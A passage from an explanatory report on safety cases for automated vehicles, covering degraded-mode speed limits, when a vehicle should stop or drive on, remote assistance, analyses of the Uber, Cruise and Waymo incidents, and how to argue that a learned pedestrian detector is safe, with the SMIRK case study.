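At the highest safe speed, the two sides are equal. Multiplying by 2*a* gives the quadratic equation *v*² + 2*atv* − 2*a*(*R* − *m*) = 0, and its positive solution is

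*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a*(*R* − *m*)) − *at*

For the shuttle, assuming a delay of half a second, braking at 3 metres per second squared and a margin of 4 metres, the limit with the long-range scanner, which the team tested at 30 metres, is 11.1 metres a second, or 40 km/h. Without the scanner, if the short-range sensors reach 12 metres, the limit drops to 5.6 metres a second, or 20 km/h. If the road is also so wet that the shuttle can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 17 km/h. At a range of 4 metres, the limit is zero, so the shuttle can no longer drive in a degraded mode and has to stop.

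The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. From 20 km/h, the shuttle takes about 2.4 seconds to stop, and a cyclist riding towards it at 5 metres a second covers almost 12 metres in that time. To stop before they meet, the shuttle would have to detect the cyclist about 20 metres away, which is further than its short-range sensors reach. The team therefore has to either rely on the cyclist to avoid the shuttle or set a lower speed limit.

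The safety case also needs a separate argument for the change of speed. When the scanner fails at 40 km/h, the shuttle takes half a second to detect the fault and almost two more to slow to 20 km/h, travelling 21 metres in that time. The last good scan covered 30 metres, so it would have shown a parked car, but not a child who stepped into the road a moment later, more than 12 metres ahead.

A degraded mode should also have a time limit, which Wood and colleagues base on the system's remaining capabilities. If the remaining sensors fail on average once every 10,000 hours, the chance of a failure is about 1 in 60,000 during a ten-minute trip but 1 in 1,000 over a ten-hour working day. It may therefore be acceptable to finish the trip but not to stay in service until the evening.

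### When is it better not to stop?

A stopped vehicle can still cause harm. Another driver may hit it from behind, passengers who get out may step into traffic, and it can block an ambulance. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis got in the way of first responders, Texas will require licences and emergency response plans. In California, emergency officials can now close an area to driverless vehicles electronically, and companies must direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, but a vehicle that has shut itself down cannot comply.

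Moving out of the way can be worse than stopping immediately. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. So the team has to compare the risks of stopping and of driving on.

Suppose the shuttle's scanner fails 400 metres before a lay-by, and the team has set a limit of 10 km/h for this stretch because of the cyclists. The shuttle would need 2.4 minutes to reach the lay-by. A recovery crew arrives 20 minutes after the shuttle stops. All the risk figures here are illustrative:

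- If the shuttle stops in its lane, the risk that another vehicle hits it is 2 in 100,000 per minute. Over 20 minutes, this comes to 40 in 100,000.
- If it creeps on, the risk of a collision is 5 in 100,000 per minute, or 12 in 100,000 over 2.4 minutes. In the lay-by, the risk is 1 in a million per minute, which adds 2 in 100,000 over 20 minutes. The total is 14 in 100,000.

Creeping on carries about a third of the risk, even though each minute of it is more dangerous than a minute of standing in the lane. To find the break-even rate *r*, in collisions per 100,000 per minute of creeping, set the totals equal:

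2.4*r* + 2 = 40, so *r* ≈ 15.8

If creeping is more than about three times as dangerous as the team assumed, the shuttle should stop in its lane. That is a small margin, given that hardly anyone will have measured how often a shuttle with a failed scanner hits something.

The result also depends on how quickly help comes and how severe the collisions are. If the crew arrived within about six minutes, stopping in the lane would be safer. If a collision while creeping did three times as much harm on average as a strike on the stopped shuttle, perhaps because pedestrians would be the victims, the weighted totals would be nearly equal, at 38 and 40. If the cabin is on fire, the shuttle should stop at once, whatever the traffic.

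The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left it to standards bodies to decide when a vehicle should stop in its lane instead of trying to reach a place to park. Based on the figures above, the shuttle should stop in its lane when the nearest stopping place is more than 7.6 minutes away, or about 1.3 kilometres at 10 km/h. The time it has already spent creeping does not affect the decision, because it has already taken that risk. The team can work out the decision in advance for each stretch of the route, so the shuttle only has to look it up.

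### Help from a distance

Under SAE International's definitions, a remote assistant, unlike a remote driver, only gives information or advice, and the automated driving system continues to do all the driving. For example, a vehicle might stop because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. An assistant can also draw a new path around unexpected roadworks.

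The shuttle might send an assistant a query, such as whether the lay-by is free or whether it may pass a row of cones. The assistant should not be able to switch off the shuttle's collision avoidance, because the view from the office may be out of date. At 10 km/h, the shuttle moves more than 8 metres in three seconds, so queries are safer when it is stationary. Each answer should expire after a short time.

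The system also needs a default action for each question in case no answer comes, and it should never treat the lack of an answer as permission. If the link drops while the shuttle is waiting to hear about the lay-by, it might creep forward only if its own sensors can confirm that the space is free, and otherwise stop in its lane.

Staffing can be harder to plan for than the link. Suppose an operator runs 200 shuttles, each of which asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes. That creates 20 requests, or one hour of work, every hour, which three assistants can easily handle. Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and all 200 shuttles ask for help at about the same time. The three assistants now have 600 minutes of work, so the last shuttle waits more than three hours. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a similar surge of requests from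 Waymo's cars. A power cut could also disable the mobile network, in which case extra staff would not help.

This is the same problem as two sensors sharing one power supply. A safety case that assumes a shuttle will wait in the lane for 20 minutes cannot rely on an assistant who may take three hours to answer. The operator could let one answer apply to every shuttle at the same junction, design the shuttles to handle dark traffic lights without asking the assistant, or run fewer shuttles.

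California's April 2026 rules set training and qualification requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, a deadline that is hardest to meet during an emergency that has stranded many vehicles. They must report vehicles that become immobilised, and the state can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. The state could learn from the reports that a fleet has outgrown its support staff, but only after vehicles have been stuck.

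### What the safety case must show for each mode

Each response needs its own claims and evidence. For the shuttle, the main ones would be:

| Mode | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Tighter limits | The working sensors cover the stopping distance at the lower speed, and the shuttle slows down soon enough |
| Finishing the trip | A second fault before the end of the trip is unlikely enough, and the shuttle can still stop if it happens |
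| Better stopping place | The route survey lists a place within reach, and the shuttle can check that it is free |
| Stop in lane | Other drivers can see the shuttle in time, and help arrives as quickly as the calculation assumes |
| Emergency braking | The brakes work after any single fault, and false alarms are rare enough |
| Waiting for remote help | The shuttle remains acceptably safe if nobody answers |

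Whatever the fallback, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium wants every vehicle to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout it. A car travelling at 120 km/h therefore needs enough reserve power to brake to a standstill. Once it has stopped, a mechanism that needs no electricity, such as the shuttle's spring-loaded parking brake, must hold it in place.

The team also has to show that the shuttle picks the right mode. Wood and colleagues call this demanding because failures can combine in so many ways. Twenty detectable faults can form 190 pairs, and few teams will test every pair in every situation. Choosing the mode by what still works is more practical. If the shuttle has 12 metres of reliable range and can still steer and brake, it can use the same rules whichever part has failed.

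Finally, the safety case should cover the return to normal operation, although Wood and colleagues leave it out because they see no direct safety relevance in it. A scanner with a loose connector, for example, may work again after a restart. If the shuttle then speeds up to 40 km/h and the scanner drops out, the shuttle will again spend dangerous seconds going too fast for its remaining sensors. The team should show that somebody has found the cause, that the scanner's readings have matched those of the other sensors for a set time, and that the shuttle lifts its limits only while stationary. Before it moves off, the shuttle must also check that no passenger who got out is standing in front of it. If a remote driver was involved, it must be clear who is in control. Hawkins and colleagues warn that ambiguity about this can lead to unexpected and unsafe actions.

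The same applies to a whole fleet. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 because of construction zones and resumed them later that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To return, Waymo has to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Meanwhile, it is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

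## What have failures on public roads shown?

Three incidents on American roads are documented well enough to follow from the first sensor reading to the outcome. None began with a broken part in the vehicle. The false claims below are reconstructed from the designs and the investigators' findings, not quoted from the companies' safety cases.

### Tempe, March 2018

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. An operator was behind the wheel to supervise the system.

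The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted the woman. When the radar first detected her, the car was 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The rest of the sequence comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

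| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
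| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving sideways across the road. It then predicted her path from how objects of the new class usually move, and vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually follow the lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

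The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time for the car to stop. Even within the limits that Uber had set on automatic braking, stopping would have taken only about 41 metres. But the software didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer avoid her within those limits.

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software therefore suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, braking that hard could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

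Removing the one-second delay alone would not have helped much. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it could increase braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation puts the impact speed without the delay at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase from 5 to 20, and with that change as well, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Someone who reviewed only the delay or only the limit could easily have missed their combined effect.

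The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its emergency braking on, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

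This left the operator as the fallback, but the claim that *the operator will notice a hazard that the software mishandles and take over in time* proved false. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked back at the road about a second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

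Uber's evidence for such a claim would have been a training course and a ban on phones. The company also pointed a camera at every operator, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a violation. A few months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one. The operator had already supervised the route 73 times, and nobody seems to have measured how well a person working alone pays attention on a route that familiar.

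After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changes, and removed the braking delay. It also stopped disabling Volvo's emergency braking, went back to having two people in each car and limited testing to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle.

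### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their reports.

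The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a traffic light. The woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal, and oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

The Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan struck her, the software recognised her only intermittently. According to the Exponent figures that Koopman cites, she entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking at once would have avoided her completely. The software sent the braking command about half a second later, in response to something occupying the road ahead, and the car struck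 her at 18.6 mph.

She was now too close to the car for its laser scanners to detect her properly. According to an extract from Exponent's report in The Autopian, the collision detector placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it recorded a side impact even though the front left wheel had run over her.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over out of traffic, although it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A mapping error contributed to the decision to move. The car dragged the woman at up to 7.7 mph until her body made a wheel spin. The software treated the spinning as a fault in the car's motion, entered a degraded mode and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A monitor meant for vehicle faults thus limited the harm without detecting a person, although her legs were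 visible to one of the side cameras throughout.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so under ISO 21448 this was a functional insufficiency. The claim that proved false was that *after a minor collision, the car reduces risk by pulling out of traffic*. That depends on the car being able to tell what it has hit and where the person is now, which its sensors are least able to do in a collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. In its recall notice to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary.

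Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including underneath it, and that a short wait for remote assistance is justified. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving, so even a brief wait might have been enough. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic had encouraged the company to get them out of the way quickly.

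Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the crisis team in San Francisco did not work it out until 3:45 the next morning. Later that day, more than 100 employees knew, but Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with its regulator, found that staff still did not mention the dragging in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. They had planned to rely on a video to show it, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

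Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, because Cruise wanted to regain public trust. Whether or not anyone meant to mislead them, regulators depend on the company to tell them when a claim in its safety case has failed. This makes Aurora's separate claim that the enterprise is trustworthy seem more useful than it first appears.

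### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits for an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo (2026) later gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. The first few hours passed without notable problems, but at about 5 pm requests began to arrive much faster than usual and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service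 at about 5:55 pm.

The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

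The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because suspending service did not clear the cars from the street. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, and the first crew at the burning substation had to move a third car. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

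SFMTA warns that its staff were too busy to write everything down, so the figure of 42 is probably too low. It also warns that its records cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, so the figure does not measure how much worse the cars made the evening.

The claim that an unsure car can safely wait because an assistant will soon answer proved false. A test with one car at one dark signal would probably have supported it, since most of the 7,000 crossings would have gone smoothly even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals. The problem appeared only when hundreds of cars needed the same few people.

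The power cut also affected the backups. Waymo's own facilities lost power, so from about 3 pm it was calling cars back to the depot. Mobile networks failed too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The hotline for emergency crews, which should have helped when remote assistance was slow, was overloaded. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system and its remote assistants treat each car as independent.

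Waymo has since added an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems. It would not disclose how many remote operators it has per car or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the next surge would overwhelm the operators again.

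The company and the city also disagree about what should follow. Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues requiring new rules. SFMTA wants operators to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans with the city. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. The city's position is more convincing, because Waymo's new tools recognise blackouts, but an earthquake would also block roads and damage networks.

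In the 2023 San Francisco incident, the car should have waited for a person, but in the 2025 incident there, the cars waited for people who were too busy. Koopman's advice to wait after a collision still holds, because collisions are rare and seldom happen to the whole fleet at once, so they will not normally create a queue. But waiting is a poor default when every car in a district may need an answer from a person in the same hour.

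### Recalls in 2026

The clearest fallback failure in a 2026 recall involved the Waymo car at the flooded road in April. The closed-freeway cases are mainly failures of detection, but they also involve what the car does after it enters. Waymo's June recall covered almost 4,000 cars, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The November recall covers 4,488 cars and followed 11 entries into closed lanes, and Waymo had no final fix at the end of that month (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). According to the description quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a car may enter a closed lane and "continue driving" in it. A safety case therefore needs an argument for how a car that has missed the signs detects its mistake and leaves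 without endangering road workers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the problem.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether a Waymo software fix had worked. Waymo had recalled its software in 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and it said every car had the correction by 17 November of that year. Most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update may still have helped, since the later period may be longer and include more cars and more attentive witnesses. But releasing an update is weak evidence that a safety claim is true again. The company also needs to count how often its cars now meet a stopped school bus and how often they drive past it.

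### Interactions, and the limits of three cases

In all three incidents, the response made sense for one vehicle with one problem, but it depended on something that the same event had undermined. Uber's braking delay was tolerable only with an attentive operator, and operators become less attentive when a system usually drives well. Cruise's pullover depended on detecting the pedestrian's position, which the impact had hidden. Waymo's cars needed quick responses to their requests, but the power cut caused the other cars to send requests at the same time.

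Ordinary failure analysis considers one fault at a time, so it can miss all of these. A reviewer could instead list everything each fallback relies on and check whether the event that triggers the fallback could also disable anything on the list. The town shuttle's fallback, "stop in the lane and wait for help", relies on the data link, the assistants, the recovery crew and other drivers seeing the shuttle, and a storm could affect all four.

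These incidents show how a safety case can fail, but not how often. Cruise described the 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such injuries occur independently, the 95% range for the rate based on that single event runs from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million, so the true rate could be much better or much worse than that of human drivers.

Larger fleets can narrow this range. By December 2025, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, and it cites "a record of improving road safety". That mileage can allow a fairly precise comparison with human drivers for common types of crash, provided that the comparison matches the roads and counts crashes in the same way. But a fleet with a good crash rate can still handle a power cut badly. Crash rates don't include a car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes without crashing.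 Even 100 million miles may include only a handful of citywide emergencies, and a blackout provides evidence about one event no matter how many cars fail in it.

Crash counts can also fail to reveal a weakness before it kills someone. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two, striking a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other. But Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. A record of how the software had classified those people would have been a better warning than the crash count.

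## Why is it hard to argue that a learned component is safe?

A neural network finds the pedestrians in pictures from the town shuttle's front camera. To train it, engineers collected pictures in which people had marked the pedestrians, and a program adjusted the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its output matched the marks well enough. No programmer wrote rules for finding a pedestrian. A part whose behaviour comes from this kind of training is called a learned component. It may miss a person even when its hardware works perfectly and its code has no programming mistakes.

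*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says that established software assurance methods do not fit learned components, because developers typically replace a detailed specification with a set of examples.

### What the usual software argument relies on

A safety argument for ordinary software starts from a specification, but nobody has a complete specification of "pedestrian". It is not obvious whether the word covers a man pushing a bicycle, a woman in a wheelchair or a child in a costume. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between what people intend and what the requirements state a "semantic gap". In one of its example requirements, the box that the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension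 than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Engineers can test this, but it doesn't define who counts as a pedestrian. In practice, the people who label the training pictures decide. If they leave out wheelchair users, the network will probably learn to leave them out too, and a test that uses the same people's labels will not reveal the problem.

The next step is normally to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. In a conventional program, a reviewer can find, read and test the lines that make it brake for an obstacle. YOLOv5s, a widely used network for detecting objects, has about 7.5 million parameters in 191 layers, and no particular group of them is the rule for detecting children. The reviewer can only feed in pictures of children and count how many the network detects.

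That count holds only for pictures like the ones in the test. A network that finds 99% of pedestrians in a sunny town may do much worse in a northern winter, when people wear hoods and thick coats. Testing on more pictures from the sunny town makes the 99% estimate more precise but doesn't show how well the network works in winter.

Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose the shuttle team discovers that the network misses people under umbrellas, adds 5,000 pictures of umbrellas and trains it again. Training can change parameters throughout the network, so it may now detect people under umbrellas but miss people on crutches. With ordinary software, engineers can often show that a change to one module leaves another unaffected. Here, the old tests were run on a network that the shuttle no longer uses. Lee and colleagues describe a worse version of this problem for AI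 applications built on another company's model, which may change without the application's owner having any say.

### Six misses in a row

The errors of a learned component also tend to cluster, which can make a reassuring calculation badly wrong. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the shuttle fails to brake only if it misses her in six frames in a row. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of this is

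0.05⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 1.6 in 100 million.

A second network might never recognise one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual coat, and miss each of the others in 4.9% of frames, independently from frame to frame. Its average miss rate is also 5%, so counting missed frames would not distinguish it from the first network. But its chance of missing a given pedestrian six times in a row is about one in 1,000, some 64,000 times the first network's. Over twelve frames, the first network's chance of missing the pedestrian every time drops to almost zero, while the second network's stays at about one in 1,000.

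Failures are likely to cluster because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. The team therefore has to count pedestrians as well as frames. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 would go unrecognised, the team would need to test the network on about 3,000 different people and have it recognise every one, so a million frames of 50 people would not be enough.

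### Neither a random fault nor an ordinary bug

Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network of this kind always gives the same answer to exactly the same picture. A corroding connector, by contrast, fails at an unpredictable moment in one vehicle. Every shuttle with the same network has the same blind spots, and so does a backup computer that runs a copy. The failure rates per billion hours that ISO 26262 uses for hardware do not describe these shared, repeatable failures.

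An error in a neural network also differs from an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can fix by correcting a faulty line and then show to be gone. The network has no faulty line to correct, and its developers expect some errors to remain however long they train it.

It still makes sense to give the network a failure probability, because the pictures it meets on the road vary at random. Pai defines it as

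*P*(failure) = Σ **1**(*x*) · *P*(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible picture *x*. The term **1**(*x*) is 1 if the network gets that picture wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and *P*(*x*) is how often the picture occurs. *P*(*x*) depends on where the shuttle drives, so if the town moves the route past a school, the failure probability may change even though the network is the same. A miss rate on a supplier's data sheet is therefore of little use in a safety case unless it comes with a description of the roads, people and weather it was measured on.

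These errors are functional insufficiencies, so they fit ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262. But ISO 21448 gives little guidance on how to collect the evidence.

### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS, the companion to SACE from the University of York, fills in much of this. It divides the work into six stages, each of which ends with a piece of the safety argument:

1. Scoping. The team decides what the vehicle needs from the component, without mentioning machine learning. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
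2. Safety requirements. The team translates this into properties that it can measure. Performance requirements might be to detect people with at least 93% accuracy and to place them within 5 pixels. Robustness requirements cover variation, such as finding people in any pose and in all the expected light.
3. Data. The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
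4. Learning. The developers train the network, record their decisions and check the result on the internal test data.
5. Verification. The team tests the network on data that had no influence on its training, or proves properties of it mathematically.
6. Deployment. The team installs the network in the whole system, tests it there and documents the errors that the rest of the vehicle must cope with.

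The third stage matters more than it would for ordinary software because the data serve as much of the specification. In a medical study that the AMLAS guidance cites, the measured errors of an unchanged model fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled the correct labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. The guidance also mentions a model for detecting acute kidney failure that was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were men, even though doctors would use it for women too.

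A team that follows AMLAS still has to choose the right performance targets. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must detect stop signs. Developers start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and divide it by the number of signs the car passes in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so they then work out how many of those frames the network has to get right. Paterson and colleagues give no figures for these steps, but arrive at a requirement to detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

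This leaves the same 5% as in the calculation above, and a network that never recognises one sign in 1,000 could meet the requirement. The example then replaces this requirement and two others, on false detections and position, with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit, so a network could make up for missed signs with fewer false alarms. Paterson and colleagues say the team must show that a network meeting the threshold still satisfies all three original requirements, and this seems to be the most difficult part.

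Chen and colleagues also object that the evidence takes a lot of work to produce, that few tools help with it, and that AMLAS does not fully cover components that keep learning during use. The AMLAS guidance focuses on networks that developers train beforehand on labelled examples.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the car industry's specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Chen and colleagues, it extends the ISO 26262 development process to cover hazards specific to AI and the boundaries and interfaces of AI components, and it adds checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data. It also covers operation, through runtime monitoring and improvements based on what vehicles encounter on the road. This helps with retraining, which AMLAS covers mainly by having the team repeat earlier stages. Because ISO/PAS 8800 is a general standard,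 it does not prescribe performance figures for a particular component, so a team that uses it with AMLAS still has to derive them.

### SMIRK: a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their evidence that a learned component is safe. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a pedestrian emergency-braking system, followed AMLAS from beginning to end, and released the software, 185 gigabytes of data and the safety case.

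SMIRK runs only in a simulator and assists a human driver. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds, a YOLOv5s network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few written rules reject impossible detections such as flying pedestrians. If confidence in the result is high enough, the car brakes as hard as it can.

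The operational design domain covers only a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who stands or moves upright in a straight line. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

The team considered two hazards, failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for something harmless. They rated the first as easy to control because the driver can brake, but that reason would not apply to a driverless shuttle.

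Engineers who had no part in developing the network tested it on 208,884 new images:

| What they measured | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

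The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved this by rejecting all the cubes and pyramids that stood in for harmless objects, but it also rejected some pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement.

Only the last row deals with clustering. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, the component meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

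The errors also cluster by person. The simulator had eight human figures, and to keep the data sets separate, the team used three for development, two for internal testing and three for verification. More than 200,000 images therefore show only three people: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images at that distance should show him. On that basis, the component misses him in more than 8% of the images that show him at that distance. The 7% limit applies to the average, which is only 3.2%, but the component is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

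SMIRK could make this worse because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the system treats it as an anomaly from then on. A single mistake about the construction worker could therefore stop the car from braking for him at all. In the system tests, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian, four of which involved the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23, and in the other two the pedestrian started within 20 metres of the car. The tests show that the parts work together, but a problem that affects one image in twelve can easily go unnoticed in four encounters.

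Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the gaps in their safety case. On their simulated road, the network never has to distinguish a pedestrian from a road sign, a tree or a deer, and every pedestrian returns the same radar signal. The anomaly detector works so poorly at close range that they switch it off within 10 metres. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The measurements sometimes make the network look worse than it is. If the network's box overlaps the true box by less than half, the test counts a false detection, even if the network has found the pedestrian's upper body and braking would be right. Most of the remaining false detections were of distant children. So a miss rate or a false detection rate is only a rough guide to what the car will do.

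One obstacle was concern about liability. Borg and colleagues' industrial partners were so worried about it that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and the team accepts that this weakens the work. A company writing a safety case for a product would face at least as much pressure over liability.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

SMIRK's 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Such numbers are often chosen this way, but an example is not a good justification. Pai instead derives the number from a safety target. His example is an aircraft system that looks for "no entry" signs during taxiing and warns the pilots if they are about to enter a restricted area.

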